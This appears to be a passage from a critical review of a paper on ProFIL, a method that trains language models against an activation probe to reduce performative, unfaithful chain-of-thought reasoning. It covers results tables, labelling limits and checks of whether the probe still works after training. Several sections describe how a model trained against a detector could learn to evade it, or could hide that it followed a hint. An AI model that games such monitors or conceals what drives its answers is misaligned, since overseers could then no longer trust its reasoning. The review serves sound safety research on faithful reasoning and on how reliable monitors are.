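| Task | Test items | Performative, ordinary training, % | Performative, ProFIL, % | Accuracy, ordinary training, % | Accuracy, ProFIL, % |
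|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 500 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 77.8 | 83.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 131 | 26.7 | 7.6 | 21.4 | 18.3 |
| Tool use | 68 | 52.7 | 46.8 | 52.9 | 55.9 |
| MMLU-Redux | 500 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 62.4 | 62.4 |

The paper summarises these results as reductions of 11% to 100%. The 100% reduction on GSM8K is from three replies to none, and the 50% reduction on MMLU-Redux is from eight to four. The change is clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty only on LiveCodeBench.

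Accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell by about four problems out of 131. For that task, the paper's main table instead gives the highest accuracy recorded during training, which rose from 30% to 37%. Parekh and Goyal acknowledge that the conclusion about accuracy depends on the measure used. They also trained the model only once under each condition, so they can't tell how much results would vary between runs.

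The filter did more than shorten the replies. A model trained with a length penalty wrote the shortest solutions on LiveCodeBench, but the probe classified 37.4% of them as performative, a higher share than after ordinary training.

### What counts as performative

ProFIL's labels are less strict than the definition of commitment by Zhang and colleagues, which requires the model's preference to last. ProFIL counts every step after the first correct forced answer as performative, even if the model would have changed its answer a step later. A model that guesses on a four-option question will be right a quarter of the time, and its later steps would then be mislabeled. Useful checking after the first correct answer also counts as performative. If a model never reaches the correct answer, none of its steps count as performative, so the method can't detect early commitment to a mistake.

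Parekh and Goyal say that their labels don't show whether the written reasoning caused the answer. A reply that follows a hint without mentioning it and stops as soon as it has an answer could pass the filter. ProFIL addresses one kind of mismatch and might leave disclosure unchanged.

Much of what the filter removed was also visible in the text. On LiveCodeBench, 72% of the highly performative replies restarted a finished solution under a heading such as "Approach" or "Explanation", compared with 3% of the replies the probe classed as faithful. None of the 131 replies from the ProFIL model did this. A simple search for repeated sections might have achieved part of this effect.

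### Does the probe still work after training?

Training against a detector can teach a model to avoid detection without changing the behaviour the detector is meant to catch. For example, a model that earns more reward when a probe classifies its activations as harmless may learn to produce such activations, which would improve the probe's score but make it unreliable. Korbak and colleagues have a similar worry about rewarding reasoning for looking good.

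ProFIL avoids the most direct version of this problem by running the probe on an unchanged copy of the base model. The model being trained can affect that copy's activations only by writing different text. The probe's score therefore depends only on the prompt and the text, so it reflects how the base model responds to the text rather than what the trained model computed while writing it. If training taught the model to settle on an answer earlier than the base model would, the probe might not detect the change.

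Parekh and Goyal checked for this in several ways. They used forced answering to make new labels for LiveCodeBench replies and found that the old probe separated them perfectly (AUC 1.000) before, during and after training. The probe had reached 0.928 on held-out examples, so this test was probably easier. A new probe trained on the updated model's activations is better evidence. It classed 29.0% of the replies as performative after ordinary training and 6.9% after ProFIL, close to the old probe's figures.

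*Drop the Act* also used language models with no access to the probe as judges. One judged 49% of the LiveCodeBench replies faithful after ordinary training and 73% after ProFIL. The paper identifies this judge as GPT-4.1, but its conference abstract reports the same 24-point gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A second judge saw pairs of replies and chose the one with more padding for its length. It chose the reply from ordinary training in 71% of pairs on GSM8K, but in only 57% on LiveCodeBench. The probe had found almost nothing to remove on GSM8K and a great deal on LiveCodeBench, so this judge and the probe seem to measure slightly different things.

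These checks make it unlikely that the model merely learned to fool the probe on LiveCodeBench, but they cover only a short period of training with a single filter. Longer training would give the model more opportunities to find wording that the probe misses. Once a developer has used a probe to select replies for training, the probe's low scores partly result from that selection. An independent check would need a second detector that had no role in the training, preferably with labels from a different kind of test.
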